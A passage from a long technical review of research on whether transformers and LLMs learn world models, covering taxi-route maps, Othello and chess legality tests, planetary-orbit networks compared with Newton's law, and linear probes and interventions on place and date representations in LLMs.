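| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
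| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The 1% test gives each turn a 1% chance of a detour, although Vafa describes it in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* as closing 1% of the streets. Shortest-path rides average just under 40 turns, so about two thirds of them would have no detour. A score of 0.69 therefore suggests that almost any detour made the ride fail.

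Shortest paths never include a wrong turn, so a detour puts models trained on them in a situation unlike their training. But a usable map would have helped them in that situation. The random-walk model, whose training data was full of unnecessary turns, performed far better after detours.

### Othello again, and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks from 2022. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5% of its games remained valid when 10% of moves were replaced with random ones. The random-game network seems to work out its board with thousands of narrow rules, so passing the tests doesn't show that a model has a single general procedure.

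They also tested LLMs, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Each statement, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1", rules out some arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it judged further statements consistently only 21% of the time. Across the eight models tested, compression scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53 and distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57.

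These scores are dated, since the models are from 2024 or earlier. The test was also strict, because a single inconsistent answer out of five failed a pair, whatever the cause. More recently, *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models' probability judgments obey the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event must equal its average over the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models, and longer reasoning was not associated with less persistent incoherence. This is a different task, so it can't show how much current models would improve on the seating puzzles, but it suggests that inconsistency hasn't disappeared.

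### An accurate map inside the random-walk model

The tests described so far used only the models' outputs. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk model. They averaged the activations over many visits to each intersection to get one direction in activation space per intersection. They could then read the taxi's location by checking which direction was most active, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

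They then tested whether the model uses this information. In each trial, the taxi was one turn from its destination. They removed the direction representing its real intersection and added the direction for another intersection, from which a different turn led to the same destination. The model switched to the turn that was correct from the new location in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they added a random intersection's direction. Other probes could predict which intersection each legal turn would lead to, with 89% accuracy for starting points they were not trained on, so the model encodes the streets as well as the intersections.

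Beckmann and colleagues also found a "goal compass", a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, over 99% of turns remained legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to superposition. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space of about 244 dimensions, so the directions overlap. This usually does little harm, partly because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two of these, its next turn is still legal. But the signal for the true position weakens sharply when a ride has lasted at least 60 turns and the destination is still at least 20 turns away. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger. This situation almost never occurs in training, but it accounted for 57%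 of the illegal endings when they generated rides like those used to reconstruct the map.

Long rides also explain much of the poor compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes to the same place, the model's activations gave the correct intersection at the end of both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those failures arose later, in the continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

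As a final check, they strengthened the signal for the true position after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. This is good evidence for their explanation, though a score of 0.69 leaves quite a lot unexplained.

The results for the two shortest-path models were very different from those for the random-walk model. The averaging method could reliably read only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other. A linear probe reached 92% accuracy on the model trained on exact shortest paths, but editing the activations along the probe's directions produced the intended turn only about 20% of the time. The high probe scores in the 2024 table were therefore poor evidence that this model used a map. The original finding of an incoherent map still holds for the shortest-path models, but it now looks wrong for the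 random-walk model.

### Training for consistency

If ordinary next-token training doesn't reward a consistent map, a different training objective might. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on the shortest-path data to predict up to eight tokens ahead. In theory, this makes the representations of routes that continue the same way more similar. It can also encourage illegal shortcuts, because it rewards correct later tokens even if the steps in between are invalid. They therefore added a penalty that keeps each long-range prediction close to the state the model reaches on the true route.

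The gains were small. The share of rides that were valid with 1% detours rose from 0.69 to 0.73. The model became slightly better at merging identical states (compression rose from 0.11 to 0.14) but worse at separating different ones (distinction precision fell from 0.36 to 0.29).

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, started from the random walks instead. They added a training objective in which the model also predicts its own next internal state, which encourages a compact summary of the route so far. They trained for six passes through the data, compared with one for Vafa and colleagues. With 75% random detours, an ordinary model trained for six passes produced 85% valid rides, and adding the new objective raised this to 95%. They reported compression scores of 0.65 and 0.71. But when Beckmann and colleagues scored the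 released models with the original benchmark code, they got only 0.52 and 0.56, compared with 0.52 for the 2024 model. Longer training and the new objective made the routes more reliable, but it's doubtful that they improved compression much.

The choice of routes has mattered more than the objective so far. Random walks enter and leave the same intersection in many directions, so a model needs to represent its location to predict which turns are possible. With shortest paths, representing direction may be enough. Beckmann and colleagues did find a working goal compass in both shortest-path models.

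### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) avoided the probability threshold in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They call a model sound if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence, so a single counterexample disproves soundness. Their method requires only a way to check whether a move is legal, not a finite set of states.

They trained 24 chess models and had adversaries play White against each one. The strongest adversary always chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Every model could be led into an illegal move, even those trained on the largest datasets, which chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary games. Against a standard next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the strongest adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games. The detour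 method from 2024, which picks the move the model considers least likely, was often no more effective than random play.

These results complicate the idea that random data is better. A model trained on 16 million human games failed only about 39% of the time when games started from familiar openings. After 60 random opening moves, the failure rate rose to 86%, still below that of the model trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity think the human-game model appears sound mainly because it steers play towards familiar positions. More training data helped with every kind of game.

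The chess results confirm that near-perfect legality can hide serious failures, but they don't show whether the models lack an accurate board or fail to use it in unusual positions. Balogh and Jelasity found some evidence that the models don't use the board much. One of their adversaries tried to make a board probe fail. When it forced an illegal move from the standard models trained on the largest datasets, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. In those cases, the model chose the move even though the probe could decode information that ruled it out. But they probed only the last layer, and a network may use its board in earlier layers. In the taxi model, for example, edits to the represented position worked best at layer 11 of 48.

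All these tests require a complete set of rules for what can legally come next, which exists for streets and chess but not for ordinary text. Later, Vafa and others used planetary orbits to test what a model carries over to new tasks.

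## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. This predicted positions very well, but it didn't explain why planets move that way and was little help with other problems. Isaac Newton later explained the same orbits by a force between the planet and the Sun:

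$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits also learns a Newtonian model. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly but did badly when retrained to predict forces. In 2026 another group attributed the poor force predictions to the experimental setup and trained small transformers whose activations do encode the force. Because that group used a different test, its results answer only part of the original question.

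### From positions to forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The training sequences list the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals, but no masses, velocities or forces. Each coordinate falls into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin is a token.

A transformer with 109 million weights, trained to predict a planet's next position, reached an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on new solar systems. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

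Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, training it further to predict the force on each of the eight planets in our solar system, given the true force at 1% of the points. They had rescaled the forces in each sequence, so masses didn't matter. The network needed only the direction of the Sun and the relative distance, but its predictions were still poor.

A second test used the size of the force, which depends on the masses, in 10,000 simulated systems. Light and heavy planets follow the same path around a much heavier sun, so the path doesn't reveal the planet's mass. The researchers therefore gave the network two true force values from every system in the test set. Within each system, only the distance changed.

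The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. They ran it on five random samples, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
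| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas don't contain the distance. As a check, the researchers built an "oracle", a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar labelled examples. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples, so the labels contained enough information to recover the law.

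Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They probably read too much into the formulas. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and each "galaxy" was a different random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. If the predictions are simply inaccurate, the search will fit their errors with a different formula each time. The table is good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that they follow five other laws.

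### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail to predict force for some reason specific to force, so Vafa and colleagues wanted a more general test of whether a network uses the state. Many rules fit any small set of examples, so every learner has to favour some rules over others when it extrapolates. This preference is its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend on the state.

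The inductive bias probe tests this in five steps:

1. Choose a world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Have every copy predict the outputs for the same new inputs.
5. Check whether inputs with the same or similar states get similar predictions across the copies.

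The final step measures whether the network treats two inputs as alike when they are alike under the world model. It doesn't measure accuracy, because many ways of extending a small dataset may be compatible with the world model.

Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples, and in each dataset the outputs were a linear function of the planet's state (its relative position, its relative velocity and the masses). They compared the network with an oracle that fitted simple functions directly to the state. The network often treated orbits with very different states alike, and treated orbits with nearly identical states differently.

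They also tried an easier version in which the two bodies had similar masses. Both bodies then move noticeably, which reveals more about their masses, and the network was given two labelled points from each test orbit. The network still did poorly, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$.

### Respecting and distinguishing states

When there are finitely many states and each output is 0 or 1, the probe reduces to two measures. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state of input $x$, and $\hat{m}_D(x)$ the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on dataset $D$. Then

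$$\text{respecting state} = P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{distinguishing state} = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Suppose a marker starts at the left end of a row of positions and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RLR both lead to position 2, while RR leads to position 3. Four copies of a network, each fine-tuned on a different dataset, might make these predictions:

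| Copy | R (position 2) | RLR (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the four copies make the same prediction for R and RLR, so the network scores 0.75 for respecting state. The score for distinguishing states comes from comparing RR with each of the other two sequences. The predictions differ in three of the eight comparisons, so the score is 3/8. A perfect network would average 1/2 on this measure, because the datasets give each position a random label and two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that a perfect score is 1.

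A network needs to do well on both measures, as with the compression and distinction tests in the street-map study. This test examines how a network learns, whereas those examined a fixed network.

### Results for a line and for Othello

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to Othello and to this kind of marker on a line, which they call a lattice. They tested transformers and four types of recurrent or related networks (including the LSTM, an older design), which carry a running summary from one token to the next. After training on sequences, every type of network chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time in both domains.

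| Network | Lattice: respecting | Lattice: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, trained on sequences | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not trained on sequences | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM, trained on sequences | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The lattice scores in the table are for five positions. All the networks did well with two positions and got worse as the number increased. The transformer was consistently the weakest, although a person can track the marker just by counting.

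The Othello scores are surprising because training on games didn't help the transformer treat identical boards alike and made it worse at telling different boards apart. Yet the same training clearly helped with practical tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned transformers on a new task, predicting which colour had more discs, accuracy was 75% without earlier training on games and 96% with it.

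The paper says that networks with better probe scores also did better on such tasks, but its own numbers indicate the opposite. It reports the correlations without their signs, and recalculating them from the published scores gives nearly the same sizes, but negative for accuracy. One untrained network with a high combined score and poor accuracy accounts for much of the negative correlation. The force results don't depend on the correlation, but it is unclear how well the probe predicts success on useful tasks.

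Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together states with the same legal next moves instead of using the full state. On a five-position line, the three middle positions all allow both directions, so a network can predict the next legal moves without telling them apart. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones. In both domains, every type of network scored lower on states with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the incorrect boards they produced often had exactly the right legal moves.

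This is compatible with the finding that linear probes read Othello boards with about 99% accuracy. A network can encode the whole board and use it to predict moves, while fine-tuning on a new task picks up some other pattern in the activations. As Vafa and colleagues point out, if a probe can read several descriptions of the state, its accuracy doesn't show which one the network will use. Their own test depends only on whether two states are equal, so it doesn't matter whether researchers label discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours". Researchers must still propose a world model in advance.

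### Three LLMs and ten numbers

The networks discussed so far were trained only on orbits or moves, whereas LLMs have also been trained on physics textbooks. In a small additional test, Vafa and colleagues gave three LLMs from 2025 a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force on it at ten of those times, and asked them to predict the force at the rest. They repeated this for five solar systems. They told the LLMs that the planet orbited a sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

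Most of the predictions were poor. The July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* lists the formulas that symbolic regression found, none of which contains the distance between the planet and the sun. The force was proportional to the planet's mass for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and to $1/(m_2 - 0.50)$ for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, where $m_2$ is the sun's mass.

These models could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied to a column of unlabelled numbers. It is hard to conclude much more than that, because the test covered only five systems, the researchers couldn't run the full probe on these models, and current LLMs are much stronger.

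### Seven thousand unrelated tokens

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the orbit network itself, starting with its tokens. Neighbouring bins represent almost the same place, but before training their vectors are random and no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

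The network that Vafa's group released had learned only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read each token's coordinate from its vector, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86. When they drew a circular orbit from these coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. Calculating a force requires the distance to the sun, which is hard to get from such a blurred map. A better map might exist in a non-linear form, as they acknowledge, or in later layers. The network's accurate predictions suggest that it could locate planets somehow.

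To see when a good map forms, they trained small transformers on simple waves. With $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the error of the map was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Lengthening the vectors beyond about eight numbers per token hardly helped.

Liu and colleagues then removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby places had similar inputs. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. The problem is that small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as input, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the network to correct small errors. With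 the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

### An ellipse or a force

Better coordinates alone didn't produce Newton's kind of model. The deciding factor was the context length, which is the number of earlier positions the network can use. Newton's law needs only two, because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

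$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - GM\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends it towards the sun. Kepler's method instead uses many past positions to work out the ellipse and then follows the curve.

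Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths on simulated orbits of a single planet. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse.

| Context length | $R^2$ for the ellipse | $R^2$ for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |

The change was gradual between these lengths. Networks with longer contexts also predicted more accurately over many steps. Liu and colleagues think this is because the ellipse is less sensitive to noise. A step-by-step calculation adds a little error each time, whereas an ellipse fitted to 100 points keeps the planet on a fixed curve.

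The supposedly shallower model was therefore the better one for the training task. Training a network only to predict does not favor a model based on forces if the input covers enough of the orbit to fit the ellipse.

### Transformers or the setup?

Liu and colleagues showed that transformers can encode gravitational force after training only on positions. This rules out the strongest reading of the 2025 result, that transformers cannot do this. They also give a plausible reason why the original network failed even the simplest force test, which required little more than the Sun's direction and distance.

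But their data was much simpler, with one planet per system, one time interval and a sun whose pull never varied. The "force" in their probes therefore depends only on the planet's position, and their networks did not have to account for the masses in Newton's law. With just two positions as input, a network also has few ways to predict the next one without calculating something like the force. The experimenters chose that limit because they already knew the form of the law, and someone looking for an unknown law would not know which limit to choose.

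Coordinate bins can't explain the other results either. The lattice task has only three tokens, for left, right and staying put, yet the transformer did worse on it than the recurrent networks. Restricting the context to the last two moves would make that task impossible, because the marker's position depends on every move so far. The best inductive bias depends on the domain, which is consistent with both groups' views. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its designers built his laws of motion into it.

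### Is an ellipse a world model?

The ellipse is a world model under most of the definitions in use. It is a compact description of the orbit that a person can understand and a network can use to predict the future, which makes it very different from a bag of heuristics. In Liu's simulations, it also carries the same information as Newton's description. The planet's position and velocity determine the ellipse. Because the strength of the sun's gravity is fixed, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the force.

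The ellipse is convenient for predicting where an undisturbed planet will be in ten years. If a passing star pulls on the planet, the old ellipse no longer applies, but Newton's law still works once the star is included in the calculation. In Andreas's ranking, the ellipse model would count as an orrery and Newton's law as a gravitational simulator.

Liu and colleagues argue that a world model needs more than accurate prediction. They also argue, though they call this speculation, that only the underlying mechanism allows reliable predictions in truly new situations. They didn't test this by disturbing an orbit or changing the sun's mass to see whether the force network would predict better. A network could compute the right force for familiar orbits without having a rule that works for others.

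### What a linear probe leaves open

Vafa's group asked whether a network uses the state when it learns a new task from a few examples. Liu's group asked whether an observer can read the force from the network's activations. Being able to read the force doesn't show that the network would use the state on a new task, because the researchers find the right direction among hundreds by training a probe on true force values. Fine-tuning the network on a handful of examples might pick out a different direction.

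Liu and colleagues' probes also can't show that the network uses the force to predict positions. Showing that would take an intervention. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a study of transformers trained on oscillators, such as a weight on a spring, in which the researchers required causal as well as correlational evidence. They concluded that the networks compute the matrix exponential, a standard method for such systems. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of the orbit networks.

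The obvious missing experiment is to fine-tune Liu's two-position network on a few force labels and run the inductive bias probe on it. The network would probably do well on the orbits it was trained on, because it already represents the force in an almost perfectly linear form. Systems with different masses would be a harder and more informative test.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, but they kept the coordinate bins and the long context, so they did not test the two changes that mattered most. They trained transformers about the same size as Vafa's on 100,000 single-planet orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They measured how well the predicted force directions matched the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The plain network averaged 0.34. The best variant,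 which predicted positions relative to the star and had an additional training objective for changes over time, averaged 0.54. Each figure comes from a single training run.

One of Christou and colleagues' model variants cut the average squared error of its predicted positions by about two thirds. But when they used a linear probe to read the planet's acceleration from the variant's activations, the result was still hardly better than assuming no acceleration.

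## Places, dates and causes in full-size language models: what is encoded and what is used

Unlike the networks trained on board games, taxi routes or orbits, an LLM learns from text about almost everything. To look for a world model in LLMs, researchers started with numerical facts, such as the latitude of a city or the year someone died. Linear probes can read these facts from an LLM's activations fairly accurately. Researchers still dispute whether the probes have found a map or only a record of which words appear together, and whether the model uses what the probes find.

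### Reading latitudes and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They collected names of places, people and artworks, along with news headlines, all with known locations or dates. They ran each one through the model and saved the activations at its last token. If $A$ holds these activations, with one row per name, and $Y$ holds the true coordinates or dates, the probe is the matrix $W$ that minimises

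$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second keeps the probe's weights small, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training data. The table gives the probe's results for the largest model, with 70 billion weights, on names that were not in that training data.

| Names | Number | What the probe predicts | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
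| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| New York Times headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

Probe accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher in larger models. A non-linear probe raised the score for places worldwide only to 0.926, so a linear probe misses little. Asking for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy considerably.

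Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that a probe's high score could mislead if the model stores only which country a place is in. The probe could learn each country's latitude from its own training data and output that number whenever it detects the country, so the latitudes would be stored in the probe rather than the model.

The researchers trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of all predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, so lower is better. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.071 with ordinary training and 0.164 for places in the left-out country. The probes tended to put the left-out country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance, which the researchers considered weak evidence that the model has a map of its own.

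Some single neurons have weights that point in nearly the same direction as a probe. Fixing one such "time neuron" at different values in the 7-billion-weight model changed the decade it predicted when completing sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. Switching off one "space neuron" worsened the model's predictions most in descriptions of tropical climates, and switching off another worsened them most in passages about Europe. These neurons clearly affect the output, but a model that stores only regions would also be expected to have a neuron for Europe, and none of these tests changed the latitude direction itself.

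### Can word co-occurrence produce the map?

Texts about neighbouring towns share many words, such as the names of rivers, dishes and politicians. A record of which words appear near each other therefore contains a good deal of geographical information, even if nothing turns it into a map. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much of this information there is by repeating the test with static word vectors. These come from an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers summarising the words found around it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages.

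Averaging gives London in England and London in Ontario the same vector. A second version avoided this by using static "entity" vectors, one for each Wikipedia article.

| Input to the probe | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Word vectors (Wikipedia2Vec), averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
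| Entity vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

The entity vectors did about as well as Llama-2 for years of death, but Llama-2 was much more precise for places. A high $R^2$ for places requires little knowledge, however. Barenholtz calculated that knowing only each place's country and guessing that country's average position would score about 0.96, higher than any of the probes on Llama-2. Within countries, the 7-billion-weight model's predictions correlated only weakly with true latitude, at 0.35.

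The probes also did much worse when a whole continent was left out than when only one country was. With a continent missing, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places. With only one country missing, the probe can use neighbouring countries that share its vocabulary, which may be why the 2023 test went better.

One of Barenholtz's results supports the map, though. Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that country labels could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Within countries, its predictions still correlated 0.55 with true latitude. Also removing what static word vectors could predict lowered the correlation only to 0.46. Llama-2 therefore has some information about where places lie inside a country, and simple word associations explain a fairly small part of it.

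The entity vectors also had an unfair advantage. They already distinguish between places that share a name, such as the different Londons, and they were trained on Wikipedia, which was also the source of the list of places. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding accuracy can't by itself distinguish a representation of the world from word associations. That seems right, and it applies to the headline result of 0.911.

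### Why word statistics form circles and maps

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why co-occurrence produces such orderly patterns. Their simplest case is the months. Assume that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, so that January and February are related in the same way as June and July. Methods for making word vectors approximately compress a table with the entries

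$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are how often each appears at all. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the compressed vectors consist of waves. The two largest components for month $t$ are proportional to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi t}{12}$$

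which puts the twelve months on a circle in the right order. Historical years don't repeat, so they form an open curve instead. A linear probe can add several waves together to approximate a straight scale and read the year from it. The same applies to latitude and longitude. The predicted shapes for months and years closely matched both word vectors and the activations of LLMs. For US states, which are unevenly spaced, the match was rougher.

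The months still formed a circle after the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August, so a handful of seasonal words is enough to recover the order of the months. Similarly, a map can emerge from texts that hardly ever mention latitude.

This explanation also weakens the objection. Word statistics have these shapes because seasons and distances affect what people write about. If a model has a usable map, it is still a map even if it came from word counts. Whether the model uses the map matters more than where it came from.

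### Testing whether a model uses its map

A philosophy paper, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), gives two conditions for an internal pattern to represent something in the world. The system's processing must respond to the relations within the pattern, and the match between pattern and world must help explain why the system succeeds. The ripples in Millière and Buckner's pond fail the first condition, because nothing in the pond responds to the word they carry.

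Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested the first condition on two small language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with under 2 billion weights. They trained probes to read cities' coordinates from the models' activations, then edited the activations to move the probes' readings closer to the true locations. These edits made the models better at predicting each city's country, while edits that moved the readings further away made them worse.

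This is causal evidence, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a map or a set of country labels. An edit that moves a city towards France on the probe's map probably also strengthens whatever marks it as French. A better test would move a city north on that map but keep it within its own country, then ask the model about the city's climate or the nearest towns.

### Correct inside, wrong in the answer

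A model can also give answers that don't match the information a probe reads from it. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found a mild form of this in spatial reasoning tasks. Probes partly recovered the relevant positions, with an $R^2$ of at most 0.40, and activation patching in the middle layers shifted the answers, but the paper describes the spatial information as fragile and "weakly integrated into decision-making".

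In May, Ding and Zhang (2026) reported a much larger gap in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They gave models descriptions of worlds and yes-or-no questions to answer from those descriptions. Some descriptions contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and two other open models. They trained a linear probe on questions where the description agrees with common sense, then applied it unchanged to 80 questions where the two conflict. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time, and the larger Qwen models did no better than the smaller ones.

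In the version with 7 billion weights, deleting the direction that carried the answer removed 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for the same question with cause and effect swapped. Deleting a random direction had almost no effect, so the model's predictions depend on this direction. But pushing the activations along it changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

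Replacing the whole activation vector with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But the replacement came almost at the end of the network, where the vector nearly determines the output, so it may largely have copied over the other question's answer.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was right 26.3% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 98.8% of the time when asked to choose the direction of cause and effect from two options labelled A and B. The model could evidently use the causal information, but not reliably to answer "yes" or "no".

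The size of the gap is uncertain. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct answers in the main test were partly tied to the format of the question, which may have made the test easier for the probe. On more carefully controlled questions, the probe on the 14-billion-weight model was always right, but so were the model's yes-or-no answers. This result supports the probe but does not reproduce the gap.

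### Readable early, but rarely effective

In *Lagged Coupling* (September 2026), Xun studied when in training a readable direction begins to influence the answer. Xun used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training, and tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion weights, at eight stages each. The tasks were short, controlled questions, some of which included a misleading cue or set the right answer against a learned expectation.

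A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The models' answers improved much more slowly. For the largest model, a measure of how well the answer scores separated the two possible cases rose from 0.52, close to chance, to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last stage.

Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, this had no clearer effect than adding random directions of the same length. In four early cases it made the answers worse. It helped in only one combination, the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

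According to the paper's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal", but in this experiment they hardly became causal at all. The early readability may only reflect something visible in the prompt's wording, which a network can pass along when it has barely begun to learn. Ruling this out would require a comparison with an untrained network or the raw text. The study gives good reason not to expect a direction that works for reading to work for steering. It doesn't show that models ignore the information, since they may use it through other directions.

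### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions stronger than their evidence allows. They use a three-level ranking from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. Observations show that two things go together. Interventions show what happens on average when somebody changes one of them. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a single case if one thing had been different.

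Their own example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, but the ranking works just as well for the latitude probe.

| Level | Test | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Read latitude from the activations of many place names | A linear probe can recover latitude for names like these | The model uses latitude |
| Intervention | Shift many cities north in the activations, then ask about their climates | This edit changes answers to these questions on average | This direction is the only mechanism, or works for other questions |
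| Counterfactual | Take one answer, such as "Oslo is colder than Rome", and establish what the model would have said if only its latitude for Oslo had been different | Latitude made the difference in this answer | Latitude makes the difference in other answers |

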